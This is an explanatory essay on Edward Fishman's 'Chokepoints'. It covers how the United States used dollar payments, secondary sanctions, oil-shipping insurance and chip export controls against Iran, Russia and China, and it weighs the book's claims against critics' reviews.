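# Edward Fishman's "Chokepoints" (2025): its argument about economic warfare and American power

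## What the book argues and how it makes its case

Edward Fishman's *Chokepoints: American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare* (2025) is a history of how the United States learned to use its place in the world economy against Iran, Russia and China. Fishman takes his definition of economic warfare from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1958 described it as one state using economic means to damage another, or threatening to do so to put pressure on it. The definition covers sanctioning a bank but not bombing one, which is conventional war.

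Fishman took part in some of the events he describes. Between 2011 and 2017 he worked at the Treasury, as special assistant to the official in charge of sanctions; at the State Department, where he worked on Iran and Russia sanctions and later joined the Policy Planning Staff; and at the Pentagon, on the staff of General Martin Dempsey, then the country's most senior military officer. He now directs the Center for Geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, according to his staff profile there, *Edward Fishman*.

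### Tools and the leverage behind them

American officials usually sort their economic weapons by the law they invoke and the agency that applies it. The Treasury or the State Department imposes sanctions, which ban dealings with named people, firms, banks or countries. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or technologies abroad. Tariffs are taxes on imports, and several agencies share responsibility for them. Fishman regards a tariff as a much lighter form of sanction because it only makes a product more expensive, while an embargo blocks it.

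In a January 2026 interview, Folkman's *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft*, Fishman said that this sorting helps officials but can confuse everyone else. He asks where the leverage comes from. A Treasury ban on an Iranian bank hurts because almost any bank that works across borders needs dollars, and a Commerce Department rule on chips hurts because the buyer cannot find comparable chips elsewhere. Without the dollar's position or the lead in chips, the same rules would do little.

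Fishman calls such a source of leverage a chokepoint, meaning a part of the world economy where one country has a dominant position and there are few or no substitutes. Dominance alone is not enough, because buyers may be able to go elsewhere. In a February 2025 podcast, the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How Economic Warfare Impacts Energy*, he imagined Bangladesh dominating T-shirt sales to the United States and then cutting them off, in which case other producers would make the T-shirts. By contrast, the dollar is involved in about 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, and only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

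The United States depends on allies for some of the chokepoints in the book. ASML is Dutch, and the insurers that cover about 95 per cent of seaborne oil cargoes are based in London. Colin Robertson, a former Canadian diplomat, wanted more on what allies do to develop and apply sanctions, as he writes in his review, *Chokepoints* (2026).

### From blockade to chokepoint

The introduction, extracted in Marketplace's *“Chokepoints” looks at the rewards and risks of modern U.S. economic warfare* (2025), opens at the Bosphorus, the strait that runs through Istanbul. Sparta ended the Peloponnesian War by destroying the Athenian fleet, seizing the strait and starving Athens of grain. On 5 December 2022 a long line of oil tankers stood at the same strait, though no hostile warship blocked the way. A few paragraphs on the US Treasury's website, more than five thousand miles away, had stopped them.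 New American and European rules barred Western firms from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above $60 a barrel. Turkey had not joined the policy, but its officials feared an uninsured spill, so they demanded extra proof of insurance from each ship.

In Anderson and Fishman's *Chokepoints* (2025), an interview for the legal site Lawfare, Fishman argues that until the mid-2000s a state needed broad international backing, warships to intercept trade, or more likely both to put heavy economic pressure on a rival. The embargo on Iraq had UN authority, and a multinational fleet patrolled the Persian Gulf from 1990 to 2003 to enforce it. Fishman believes the director of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can now do more harm by signing a document than that fleet did.

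Private firms make this kind of economic warfare possible. A foreign bank typically makes and receives dollar payments through an account at a US bank, called a correspondent account. Washington bans dealings with, say, an Iranian bank, then threatens foreign banks with secondary sanctions, which are penalties for dealing with the banned party even where their own law allows it. A global bank that lost its access to dollars would probably go bankrupt, so it drops the Iranian customer, and Washington doesn't need any other government's consent.

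Fishman calls the bankers who carry out such orders the "infantry" of American economic wars. Washington does not fully control how its orders are applied, because compliance officers at banks, oil companies and technology firms decide which transactions to refuse, and some refuse business that the rules allow. For that reason Fishman rejects the common comparison of targeted sanctions with precision-guided bombs. He prefers to compare the new tools with the arrival of air power, which let governments strike an enemy at less risk to their own people and so made them more willing to strike.

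Modern economic warfare differs from a blockade in how pressure reaches its target, but military force has not retreated. African Business' *Chokepoints review* (2026) points to the American intervention in Venezuela and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026, in which Iran used the Strait of Hormuz as a chokepoint of the old kind. A blog post, Naked Keynesianism's *Chokepoints and the resilience of American power* (2026), goes further and argues that control of payments coerces anyone only because American fleets, bases and alliances stand behind it. The post cites no bank that obeyed a sanctions order out of fear of the navy, and in Fishman's account bankers feared losing access to dollars and damaging their reputations. The argument is stronger when applied to the long-run question of whether the dollar could keep its place without American military power.

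### An accidental source of power

Fishman traces the chokepoints to decisions made for other purposes. President Nixon cut the dollar's link to gold in the early 1970s, and a 1974 deal with Saudi Arabia helped to create the petrodollar system, in which exporters sell oil for dollars. The end of the Cold War then brought China and the former Soviet bloc into global markets. Businesses concentrated finance and technology in a few places because it was profitable. American officials discovered how they could use these chokepoints only in the 2000s, with new legal powers and a growing readiness to punish violations.

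Fishman draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for his underlying theory. Their *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) explains why networks that look decentralised tend to grow hubs. Newcomers attach themselves to well-connected members, a service gains value as more people use it, and routing traffic through a central operator is cheaper. Once a hub exists, it is hard for any one member to leave, because a rival network is worth little until many others move too. A state with authority over the hub can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

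A state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has domestic institutions that can compel the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing financial messaging with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies together could both read the traffic and exclude a country. On the internet, the United States could read the traffic but had no institution with the power to demand that other states be cut off.

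Fishman adopts Farrell and Newman's ideas that the hubs arose without a plan and that controlling them gives a state the power to exclude others, but he gives surveillance a smaller part. He adds the inside story of how officials came to use that power, and he stretches the concept. Farrell and Newman distinguish a state's position in a network from two older sources of power, the size of its market and a buyer's dependence on one supplier. Fishman's definition of a chokepoint also includes dependence on a single supplier, and the economic weapons he covers include tariffs, which work mainly through market size. His concept therefore combines sources of power that may erode at different rates. A country can in principle replace a supplier on its own, even if doing so is expensive, but it can't replace the dollar unless its trading partners also switch.

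The dollar's power as a chokepoint was only partly accidental. Washington made its arrangement with Saudi Arabia deliberately and had its own reasons to want the world to use dollars, but nobody at the time planned to use the dollar's position to throw a country out of the banking system.

### Three claims

The thesis contains three claims, and any of them could fail while the others stood.

Fishman argues that a state that controls a chokepoint can do serious economic damage to another, even if it acts alone. His preferred evidence is from 2018, when President Trump restored sanctions on Iran against the wishes of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran's economy still shrank steeply.

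Harming a rival is different from changing its policy. Fishman treats pain as a means, and said of that same campaign that pressure without a feasible political goal is "useless". By his account, some measures were never meant to change a rival's behaviour. The tariffs and export controls of Trump's first term were meant to slow China's technological progress and remake its trade with the United States, so their success can't be measured by whether Beijing made concessions.

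Finally, Fishman claims that using a chokepoint weakens it, because targets and bystanders see what they stand to lose and start building substitutes. He compares sanctions to antibiotics, which lose their effect with overuse. A version of this idea also appeared in the earlier work. In Krugman's *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026), Farrell recalls arguing that the more a power exploited its hubs, the more others would defend themselves or retaliate. The idea creates a dilemma for policymakers, because the measures that hurt most also give the strongest reason to build substitutes.

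### History told through officials

Fishman says he thinks less in frameworks than in individual decisions, and he organized the book that way. Its 68 chapters average about six pages and are grouped into six parts, in roughly chronological order.

| Part | Title | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| One | Building the Chokepoints | 36 |
| Two | Iran and the Bomb | 90 |
| Three | Russia's Imperial Land Grab | 88 |
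| Four | China's Bid for Technological Mastery | 82 |
| Five | Russia's Invasion of Ukraine | 82 |
| Six | The World Economic Rupture | 26 |

Fishman's *Chokepoints* has about 170 pages on Russia, across two parts, and a 26-page part on how other countries respond and try to break free. A short conclusion follows on what Fishman calls the impossible trinity. The book has a cast of characters and a glossary at the front and more than eighty pages of notes at the back.

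Most of the book's characters are officials whom few readers will know. Stuart Levey, the first head of the Treasury's office for terrorism and financial intelligence, is central to much of the Iran story. Daleep Singh, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, is a leading figure in the account of the 2022 sanctions. The officials work by trial and error. A 2005 measure against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau with North Korean clients, persuaded Treasury officials that they could isolate a country through the banks it used. They applied the idea to Iran, and later teams adapted it for Russia and extended its logic to Chinese technology companies. In the view of City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, the great merit of the book's narrative method is that it shows how officials stumbled on their leverage at every step.

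It also shows how much depended on circumstance. Iran's nuclear programme rose to the top of the agenda after 2005, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly and few Americans wanted a third, so economic pressure became the default. Fishman recalls that perhaps two or three people in a Situation Room meeting of experts knew enough about sanctions to discuss the substance, and perhaps one at cabinet level. Sanctions teams improvised in the middle of a crisis, whereas the Pentagon rehearses its war plans. He therefore proposes a permanent economic war department. *Ms. Maggie McGinnis reviews “Chokepoints”* (McGinnis, 2026) describes it as a body drawing on State, Commerce, the Treasury, the CIA and business.

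In his Lawfare review, *A Primer on 21st-Century Economic Weapons* (2025), Alex Zerden, who once worked at the Treasury, praises Fishman's account of the Treasury's rivalry with the State Department. He also highlights Fishman's remark that White House officials were "constantly fixated on gasoline prices". The Obama and Biden administrations were reluctant to target Russian oil and gas because they feared higher gasoline prices. Sanctions may therefore disappoint because officials held back, and a study that only matched sanctions with outcomes would miss this.

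This closeness to the officials also has drawbacks. City Journal finds relatively little technical economic detail in the book and says this limits what a reader learns about how the economic weapons work. Zerden, however, admires the technical explanation. They may be looking for different things, since a reader can learn how a payment from Tehran passes through New York without learning how much of Iran's slump came from sanctions and how much from its own government's mistakes.

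Zerden would have liked more on North Korea, Venezuela, terrorist financing, drug trafficking, the humanitarian effects of sanctions, and the prosecutors and financial regulators who punish violations. The last gap bears on the book's central argument. Fishman himself told Lawfare that bankers became reliable enforcers only after a series of penalties, such as the fine of about $9 billion on the French bank BNP Paribas in 2014. Zerden notes that the book mentions this fine only briefly.

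The historian Quinn Slobodian is much harsher. In *Damming the Big Ocean*, his review in the New York Review of Books, he describes a generation of policymakers "giddy" at the prospect of war without guns, calls the project a failure and doubts that Fishman sees this. The doubt seems unfair, since Fishman warns of overuse and wants at least a dozen sanctions programmes abolished. Naked Keynesianism reports that Slobodian also accuses Fishman of neglecting what sanctions do to ordinary people. That charge is better founded, because Zerden, a far friendlier reader, noticed the gap as well.

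The choice of cases is a harder problem. Fishman picked Iran, Russia and China partly for their importance and partly because American officials developed most of their new tools in dealing with them. These cases suit a history of the tools but are a poor basis for estimating how often they work, since that estimate should also include the dozen programmes he would scrap. His witnesses are also mainly the people who designed the measures. They can explain their own intentions and fears, but they had to infer from the outside why Tehran negotiated or why Moscow did not withdraw, and they had a stake in the answer.

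## Control of the dollar: Iran and Russia

Fishman's strongest evidence that Washington can damage a rival without a blockade comes from its control of the dollar. Iran is his best example of how that damage can lead to a concession. Russia is a harder case for his argument, because American and European officials used some of the same methods against it in 2014 and 2022, and Russian troops stayed in Ukraine.

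### How a dollar payment passes through New York

A company in Belarus sells fertilizer to a customer in Azerbaijan and asks to be paid in dollars. Neither company nor its bank is American, but the Belarusian bank keeps a dollar account at Citibank, and the Azerbaijani bank keeps one at JPMorgan Chase. JPMorgan takes the money from the Azerbaijani bank's account and settles with Citi by moving funds between their accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Citi then credits the Belarusian bank, which pays the exporter. SWIFT, a messaging network based in Brussels, carries instructions between banks but not the money.

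This example comes from a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute of a study by the economists Matvos and Neiman (2026), *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*. Washington can stop the payment at Citi or JPMorgan because both must obey American law. If the Treasury sanctioned the Belarusian bank, Citi would probably close that bank's account. American banks also filter payments from overseas for sanctioned names and embargoed countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in its case against BNP Paribas.

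The exporter's bank could still receive dollars through a longer chain of banks outside the United States, but every extra link adds checks and ties up money, and without the Federal Reserve each bank risks the next one not paying. The exporter could also change banks or ask to be paid in yuan. Matvos and Neiman tracked sanctioned banks, most of them Russian, from 2021 to 2025. The share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 per cent before sanctions to 28 per cent afterwards. About $9 billion of Iranian funds still passed through American accounts in 2024 by way of foreign companies and banks, according to Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation.

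The usual measure of the dollar's dominance comes from a three-yearly survey of currency trading by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of 89.2 per cent of trades, up from 88.4 per cent in 2022, according to the BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). The euro's share was 28.9 per cent. The shares of all currencies add up to 200 per cent because every trade involves two. Much of this trading is hedging and short-term borrowing, so the dollar's share does not measure how much of world trade companies settle in dollars.

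Correspondent accounts are a better measure of Washington's leverage. Matvos and Neiman found that, among banks in emerging and developing economies that list their correspondents, 90 per cent had one for dollars, 88 per cent for euros and 34 per cent for yuan. The euro is therefore the obvious alternative for banks cut off from the dollar, but European governments can block access to it.

### Why foreign banks obey

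Primary sanctions cut an Iranian bank off from banks in New York. Secondary sanctions threaten foreign banks with the same exclusion if they serve the Iranian bank, even when that business does not involve the United States.

Few banks test the threat because they could lose far more than they earn from Iran. Suppose, using invented figures, that a European bank earns $50 million a year from Iran and $2 billion a year from business that needs dollars. If a cut-off would cost it one year of dollar earnings, Iran is worth keeping only while the yearly risk of a cut-off stays below $50 million divided by $2 billion, or 2.5 per cent. If the bank expected to be shut out for five years, the limit would fall to 0.5 per cent. Washington can therefore deter banks from dealing with Iran even if it would probably not carry out the threat.

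By the same reasoning, a firm with no dollar business has no reason to obey US sanctions. The small private refineries in China's Shandong province that buy most of Iran's oil do almost no dollar business. Fishman told the Center on Global Energy Policy in early 2025 that they were still vulnerable because their banks and suppliers need dollars, and noted that Shandong's port authority had just banned sanctioned tankers. More than a year later, the historian Jamie Martin, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, described the refineries as unworried and still buying huge quantities of Russian and Iranian crude.

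Fines showed large banks how much they could lose. BNP Paribas forfeited $8.83 billion in 2014 and paid a $140 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. That is about 180 years of the imaginary bank's Iranian earnings. But the case is an odd example of secondary sanctions, because BNP broke primary ones. It moved payments for banned clients through the American financial system and hid who they were. Just over $650 million of the payments involved Iran, compared with $6.4 billion for Sudan. Most big banks had already left Iran by 2010, so the settlement does not explain why they left. It mattered more after 2015, when Washington wanted them to return.

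### From Macau to Iran's central bank

In September 2005 the U.S. Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern" under the Patriot Act. The Treasury did not finish the rule barring the bank from American correspondent accounts until March 2007, but by then most Asian banks had already dropped it and Macau's government had frozen $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea walked out of nuclear talks and in 2006 tested its first nuclear device. Officials learned from this case how to isolate a country, even though isolation did not change North Korea's policy and may have hardened it.

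Stuart Levey applied the method to Iran. American diplomats had usually asked foreign ministries to impose their own sanctions. From 2006, Levey went directly to the heads of more than a hundred banks with declassified intelligence on how Iran used their services to pay for its nuclear programme and for armed groups abroad. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary and a former head of Goldman Sachs, helped him get many of these meetings, as Fishman recounts in ChinaTalk's *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*. Many banks stopped doing business with Iran to protect their reputations, before Levey had to threaten them.

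Assessing his own work in 2008, Stuart Levey said that at most five major banks had cut off or sharply reduced their business with Iran when the campaign began, and that only a few had still not done so (*Prepared Remarks of Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Stuart Levey*). The same day, the Treasury closed the "U-turn" exemption, which had let American banks handle dollar payments for Iran if the money went from one foreign, non-Iranian bank to another.

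Some banks in places such as Dubai and Turkey kept doing business with Iran. In 2010 Congress, which doubted that President Obama would be tough enough, passed a law to deal with them. The resulting federal regulation requires the Treasury to restrict or forbid the American accounts of any foreign bank that it finds knowingly doing certain business with Iran. Levey could now tell bankers that the law would require him to act, which made dealing with Iran riskier for them. A UN resolution that summer linked Iran's banks and energy industry to its nuclear programme, so American officials could present their demands as support for international law.

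The United States had let foreign banks keep dealing with Iran's central bank because it collected the country's oil revenue. Obama's advisers feared that banning those dealings would immediately take 2.5 million barrels a day off the market and send prices soaring. The Senate voted 100 to 0 for a ban anyway. The administration then negotiated two provisions that made it workable. Banks could keep paying Iran's central bank if their country significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil every six months. Later, the money also had to stay in an escrow account in the buyer's country, where Iran could spend it only on permitted trade with that country. A Chinese bank that complied kept its access to dollars, and Chinese exporters gained a customer that couldn't spend the money elsewhere. Fishman says that about $100 billion accumulated in such accounts within 18 months.

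Estimates of the damage vary because they measure different things. Fishman's figure of a 60 per cent fall refers to barrels exported up to the nuclear deal, and Martin's figure of nearly 30 per cent refers to oil revenue in 2012. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has data on both. Iran exported 2.5 million barrels of crude a day in 2011, 1.5 million in 2012 and 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013, according to the EIA's *Iran's oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013). Revenue fell from $95 billion in 2011 to at most $69 billion in 2012. The 2012 figure is based on the assumption that Iran gave no discounts and received all its money in hard currency, so the real loss was probably larger.

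Fishman calls these oil sanctions unilateral, which does not fit well with the account in EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). The European Union imposed its own embargo, and in July 2012 it barred European insurers, who dominated the tanker market, from covering Iranian cargoes. Exports fell below a million barrels a day that month, then partly recovered once Japan, South Korea and India provided their own guarantees for the ships and China and India accepted an Iranian insurer. The EIA singles out the insurance ban as particularly effective.

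Luck helped too. American shale producers were adding between 1 and 1.5 million barrels a day to world supply each year, roughly what Iran lost, so prices held steady. Jason Bordoff, who worked in the Obama administration and interviewed Fishman for the Center on Global Energy Policy, doubts that such conditions will return soon.

The sanctions that Washington reimposed on Iran in 2018, over European objections, are better evidence that it can act alone. The EIA reported that Iran's exports of crude and condensate, a very light oil, fell from about 2.7 million barrels a day in June to 1.9 million in September, before the energy sanctions had taken effect.

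### Did pressure produce the nuclear deal?

Iran's currency collapsed in 2012, and the price of some staple foods doubled. In June 2013 Hassan Rouhani, whom Fishman calls a dark horse, won the presidency on a promise to get the sanctions lifted. Iran reached an interim agreement that November, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Fishman argues that hardship caused a "psychological shift" in the Iranian elite, and he told ChinaTalk that sanctions were the "critical unlock" for the deal.

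Martin thinks Fishman does not explain how the slump shifted power between Iran's factions or changed the calculations of Ayatollah Khamenei, then the supreme leader. Iran's president works within limits set by the supreme leader, and candidates need the approval of the Guardian Council. The threat of a military attack may also have moved Khamenei. Even so, Martin accepts that this may be the most plausible case of sanctions forcing a major diplomatic turn.

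The objection is a good one, because Rouhani's victory shows that many voters wanted relief, but not why Khamenei let him negotiate for it. Fishman also cites a consensus between Democrats and Republicans that sanctions worked, but that is only evidence of opinion in Washington. The terms of the deal are stronger evidence for his argument. Iran's leaders gave up part of a programme they valued in exchange for relief, so relief must have been worth something to them. It is unknown whether they would have made a similar deal under milder pressure.

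Fishman estimates that the sanctions of 2018 hurt Iran on nearly the same scale as those of 2012, yet this time Tehran made no deal. Katzman (2019), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote that the pressure had prompted Iran to stop honouring some of its nuclear commitments, and that Iran was refusing talks on a revised agreement. In the earlier campaign Obama offered a bargain that other powers supported, whereas in 2018 President Trump had just abandoned one. Fishman concludes that pressure needs an achievable political goal, but the comparison also weakens any claim that sanctions alone brought Iran to an agreement.

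Iran had also found the relief disappointing. European firms could legally return to Iran after the deal, but American banks still could not handle Iranian business, and OFAC's *Iran Sanctions* guidance keeps the U-turn route closed. A European bank might lend to an Iranian company and then be unable to pass the dollars through New York. Bankers remembered the BNP settlement and worried about what a Trump presidency might bring. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, tried to reassure them in person. Levey, by then HSBC's chief legal officer, publicly argued against returning. The fear Levey had spent years creating persisted when the government wanted it to ease, so Washington had less to offer in exchange for concessions.

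Trump's withdrawal proved the cautious bankers right. Iran enriched more uranium and removed international inspectors. American aircraft bombed several of its enrichment sites in 2025, and in 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war, which had reached a ceasefire by early April. Martin concludes that the sanctions turned out to be a prelude to war rather than an alternative to it. The sequence of events supports him, although it includes Trump's decision to leave an agreement that the earlier sanctions had helped secure. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during the war, the Treasury waived sanctions on some Iranian oil shipments to bring prices down.

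### Russia in 2014

Obama's team had recently reached the interim deal with Iran when Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. Russia had the world's eighth-largest economy and supplied about a third of the EU's energy imports. American companies also had more to lose than they had in Iran. Exxon had billions of dollars at stake in Russian oil projects, and its chief executive lobbied against sanctions. By Fishman's account, members of Congress who had pressed for ever harsher measures against Iran were warier this time of hurting companies in their own states and districts.

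The first sanctions targeted businessmen and officials close to President Putin. Vladimir Yakunin, the head of the state railways, said he was flattered to be on the list. On 16 July the United States barred some large Russian banks and energy companies from its capital markets. A day later Russian-backed forces shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing almost 300 people, most of them Dutch. European governments soon adopted similar measures. Western governments also blocked exports to Russia of technology for deepwater, offshore and shale drilling.

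These restrictions were much narrower than the ones on Iran. Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks, could still make dollar payments but could no longer raise new money or refinance old debts in the West.

Fishman says the sanctions pushed Russia to the brink of a meltdown that winter, though he acknowledges that a fall in oil prices accelerated it. Brent crude dropped from $111 to $62 a barrel between June and December, mainly because of American shale, and Russia relied so heavily on oil exports that it would have suffered even without sanctions. The two shocks probably made each other worse, since companies that couldn't refinance their foreign debts needed hard currency just as oil was bringing in less of it. Comparing Russia's economy before and after July 2014 cannot show how much of the damage each shock caused.

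The crisis did have political effects, some of them on the governments that had imposed the sanctions. President Hollande of France said he did not want to bring Russia to its knees, and alarm in Europe hastened the second Minsk ceasefire agreement of February 2015. Russia kept Crimea, and the sanctions barely tightened for years, as Fishman told the Center on Global Energy Policy in 2022. Meanwhile, Moscow prepared for the next round of sanctions.

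### The threat that failed and the reserves

By the autumn of 2021 American intelligence agencies had worked out that Putin planned to invade Ukraine. President Biden promised severe sanctions if he did. Daleep Singh planned the sanctions with officials in Brussels and London, sometimes on ordinary telephone lines so that Russian spies would hear the preparations were real. The resulting "Day Zero" package hit Sberbank, VTB and Russia's technology imports. It largely spared oil because American inflation was at a forty-year high.

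Putin invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within days the United States and its allies went well beyond their own plan and froze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank held abroad. Russia could no longer sell these reserves to buy rubles in a crisis. Fishman notes that Putin had left about half of Russia's reserves exposed, which suggests he did not expect the freeze. Allied officials had thought it too radical to consider before the war, so they never threatened it, and their heaviest sanction did nothing to deter him. Fishman doubts that a stronger threat would have worked anyway, after eight years in which Putin had found the consequences of seizing Crimea bearable.

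Some observers predicted that Russia's economy would collapse. The central bank raised interest rates to 20 per cent and restricted the movement of money out of the country, while high oil prices brought in foreign currency. Rosneft and Gazprom, the energy companies, together earned more than a billion dollars a day, enough to match the frozen sum in about ten months, although not all of the money reached the state. In Iran, by contrast, the measures against the central bank had sharply reduced oil income and trapped much of what remained. The allies did not introduce a price cap to limit Russia's oil earnings until December 2022.

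By Martin's figures, Russia's economy grew by 4.3 per cent in 2024, compared with just over 1 per cent for Britain's. That is evidence against the forecasts of collapse. But wartime growth is a poor guide to living standards, because tanks and shells count as output, and the economy may still be suffering slower damage from lost technology and investment. By the spring of 2026 the war with Iran had raised the value of Russia's energy exports. In March the US Treasury waived some sanctions on Russian oil shipments to bring prices down, without any concession from Moscow.

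## Control of technology and oil shipping: China and Russia

American officials extended the method they had used on banks to trade in goods. A chip factory in Taiwan depends on American machines much as a bank in Dubai depends on dollars, and in 2022 most of the tankers that carried Russian oil depended on insurers in London. The results have differed. China still makes far fewer advanced chips than it wants, while Russia earned more from fossil fuels in October 2026 than in any month for almost four years.

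### How a US licence requirement reaches a foreign factory

Suppose Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs a chip and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make it. No American company sells Huawei anything in this transaction. Under older US rules, Washington could usually require a licence for a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and a Taiwanese chip falls far below that.

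Under the foreign direct product rule, TSMC needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship any chip made with American machines or software if the buyer or the type of chip is on a restricted list. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If TSMC ignored the rule, the department could fine it and forbid American firms to sell it machines, spare parts and software. Huawei brought in about 14 per cent of TSMC's sales in 2019, but TSMC gave up that business in 2020 because it could not have served its other customers without American equipment.

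### ZTE and Huawei

Washington could cripple ZTE, a smaller Chinese telecoms company, without the rule because ZTE bought many of its chips directly from American firms. In 2017 ZTE admitted sending American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and in April 2018 it banned American firms from supplying the company for seven years. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations.

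President Trump rescued ZTE, complaining that too many Chinese jobs were at risk and describing his help as a favour to President Xi, with whom he was negotiating over trade. By July ZTE had paid a further $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by Washington, and the Commerce Department lifted the ban. The University of Navarra's *Economic warfare* (2026), a review of Fishman's book, credits American measures with curbing ZTE's growth. But Chinese leaders had seen how quickly Washington could shut down one of their large companies, and that the president would readily bargain over it.

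Huawei was harder to stop. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Fishman told Folkman that the decision came from frustration that Xi had gone back on trade commitments. Huawei lost Google's apps, which hurt its phone sales abroad, but it designed its own chips and TSMC kept making them. Commerce stopped this in the summer of 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. Fishman thinks the pandemic was a large part of the reason for the extension.

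The change also led Britain to ban Huawei from its 5G networks, which American lobbying had failed to achieve. In January 2020 the government had allowed Huawei a limited role. In July, after security officials concluded that the chip ban would force Huawei to use less trustworthy parts, the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand.

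### From one company to an industry

In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from punishing named companies to restricting a whole class of technology. Its rules required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, wherever they were made, and the machines for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House, explained their focus on hardware in Lindsay's *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He divides the ingredients of AI into hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications. He thinks China equals or beats the United States in most of them, and that hardware is the only one in which either country has a really big lead. A country's computing power is roughly the number of its chips multiplied by the performance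 of each, so a government can limit both for a rival by restricting chips and the machines that make them.

The United States could not cut off China's supply of advanced chipmaking equipment alone. Five companies make the vast majority of the most advanced equipment. Three are American, one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron) and one is Dutch (ASML). If the American companies alone had stopped selling to China, Chinese factories could have bought some of the same kinds of machine from Tokyo Electron, and the American companies would have lost business for little gain. ASML's most advanced machines have no substitute. The Dutch government had withheld export licences for them since 2019, but ASML still sold China an older type that can produce fairly advanced chips with more steps and more waste.

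Washington had some power to compel cooperation, since ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, but it preferred to negotiate. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls during 2023, and Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up. Fishman's claim that a state can act alone is therefore much weaker for chips than for dollars, because every dollar payment that settles in New York is already under American law.

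### Sanctions that can end and controls that may not

Fishman compares ordinary sanctions to a penalty box, where a country stays until it changes its behaviour and then returns to normal trade. He told Folkman that when he was in government, anyone who proposed sanctions just to hold back another country's economy would have been "shot down". In his view, Trump's first-term measures against China broke with this approach because they had the structural aims of slowing Chinese technology and moving manufacturing back to America. He also considers the 2022 sanctions on Russia structural.

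This difference affects how a target responds. Iran could hope to regain its oil customers by limiting its nuclear programme, but China can do nothing in particular to gain access to the best chips, so it makes sense for China to make its own. American controls then only delay China, and their value depends on how the United States uses the extra time. Fishman concludes that Washington must also invest at home, and he admits that China has far more practice at this kind of industrial policy. Congress began this investment in July 2022, when it approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry.

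Trump has not always treated the controls as permanent. In December 2025, after China had restricted exports of rare earths, he agreed to let it buy Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that the rules had previously barred it from buying. Fishman said the following month that the United States had "completely taken its foot off the gas". If a president will trade part of a structural control for concessions, Beijing has a reason to bargain as well as to develop its own technology, and to look for things Washington needs that it can use to win relief.

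### Do the chip controls still work?

The argument that they do is based on quantity. In Schneider's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire pointed out that in 2019 Huawei had designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, which TSMC made. After losing TSMC, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024, and that year's chip was substantially worse relative to its rivals. Huawei's published plans showed no chip better than its current best until the end of 2027, by which time Nvidia expected to have one 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.

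The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 in 2026, double the previous year's output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Nvidia expected to make 5 million in 2025, and McGuire judged each to be five or six times as good as a Huawei chip. Even using the higher estimate of Huawei's output and the lower estimate of Nvidia's advantage in quality, Nvidia's chips would provide more than 80 times as much computing power in total. Huawei can link many weaker chips together, but this helps only if it can make enough of them.

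These estimates come from McGuire, an official who helped design the policy, and he acknowledged that others thought Huawei could make millions of chips a year. He also warned that American chip companies had a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress once Washington began to allow sales of chips only slightly better than China's best.

The opposing argument is that the controls have given China the industry it lacked. Until 2020 Huawei sent its most demanding orders to TSMC in Taiwan. Since then it has had to use Chinese factories, which have gained the money and experience that TSMC used to get. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and McGuire says the company now produces more than 50 million phone chips a year. Its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024. Jamie Martin, in the London Review of Books, calls the recovery spectacular and notes that Huawei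 has put billions into AI chips and smart cars.

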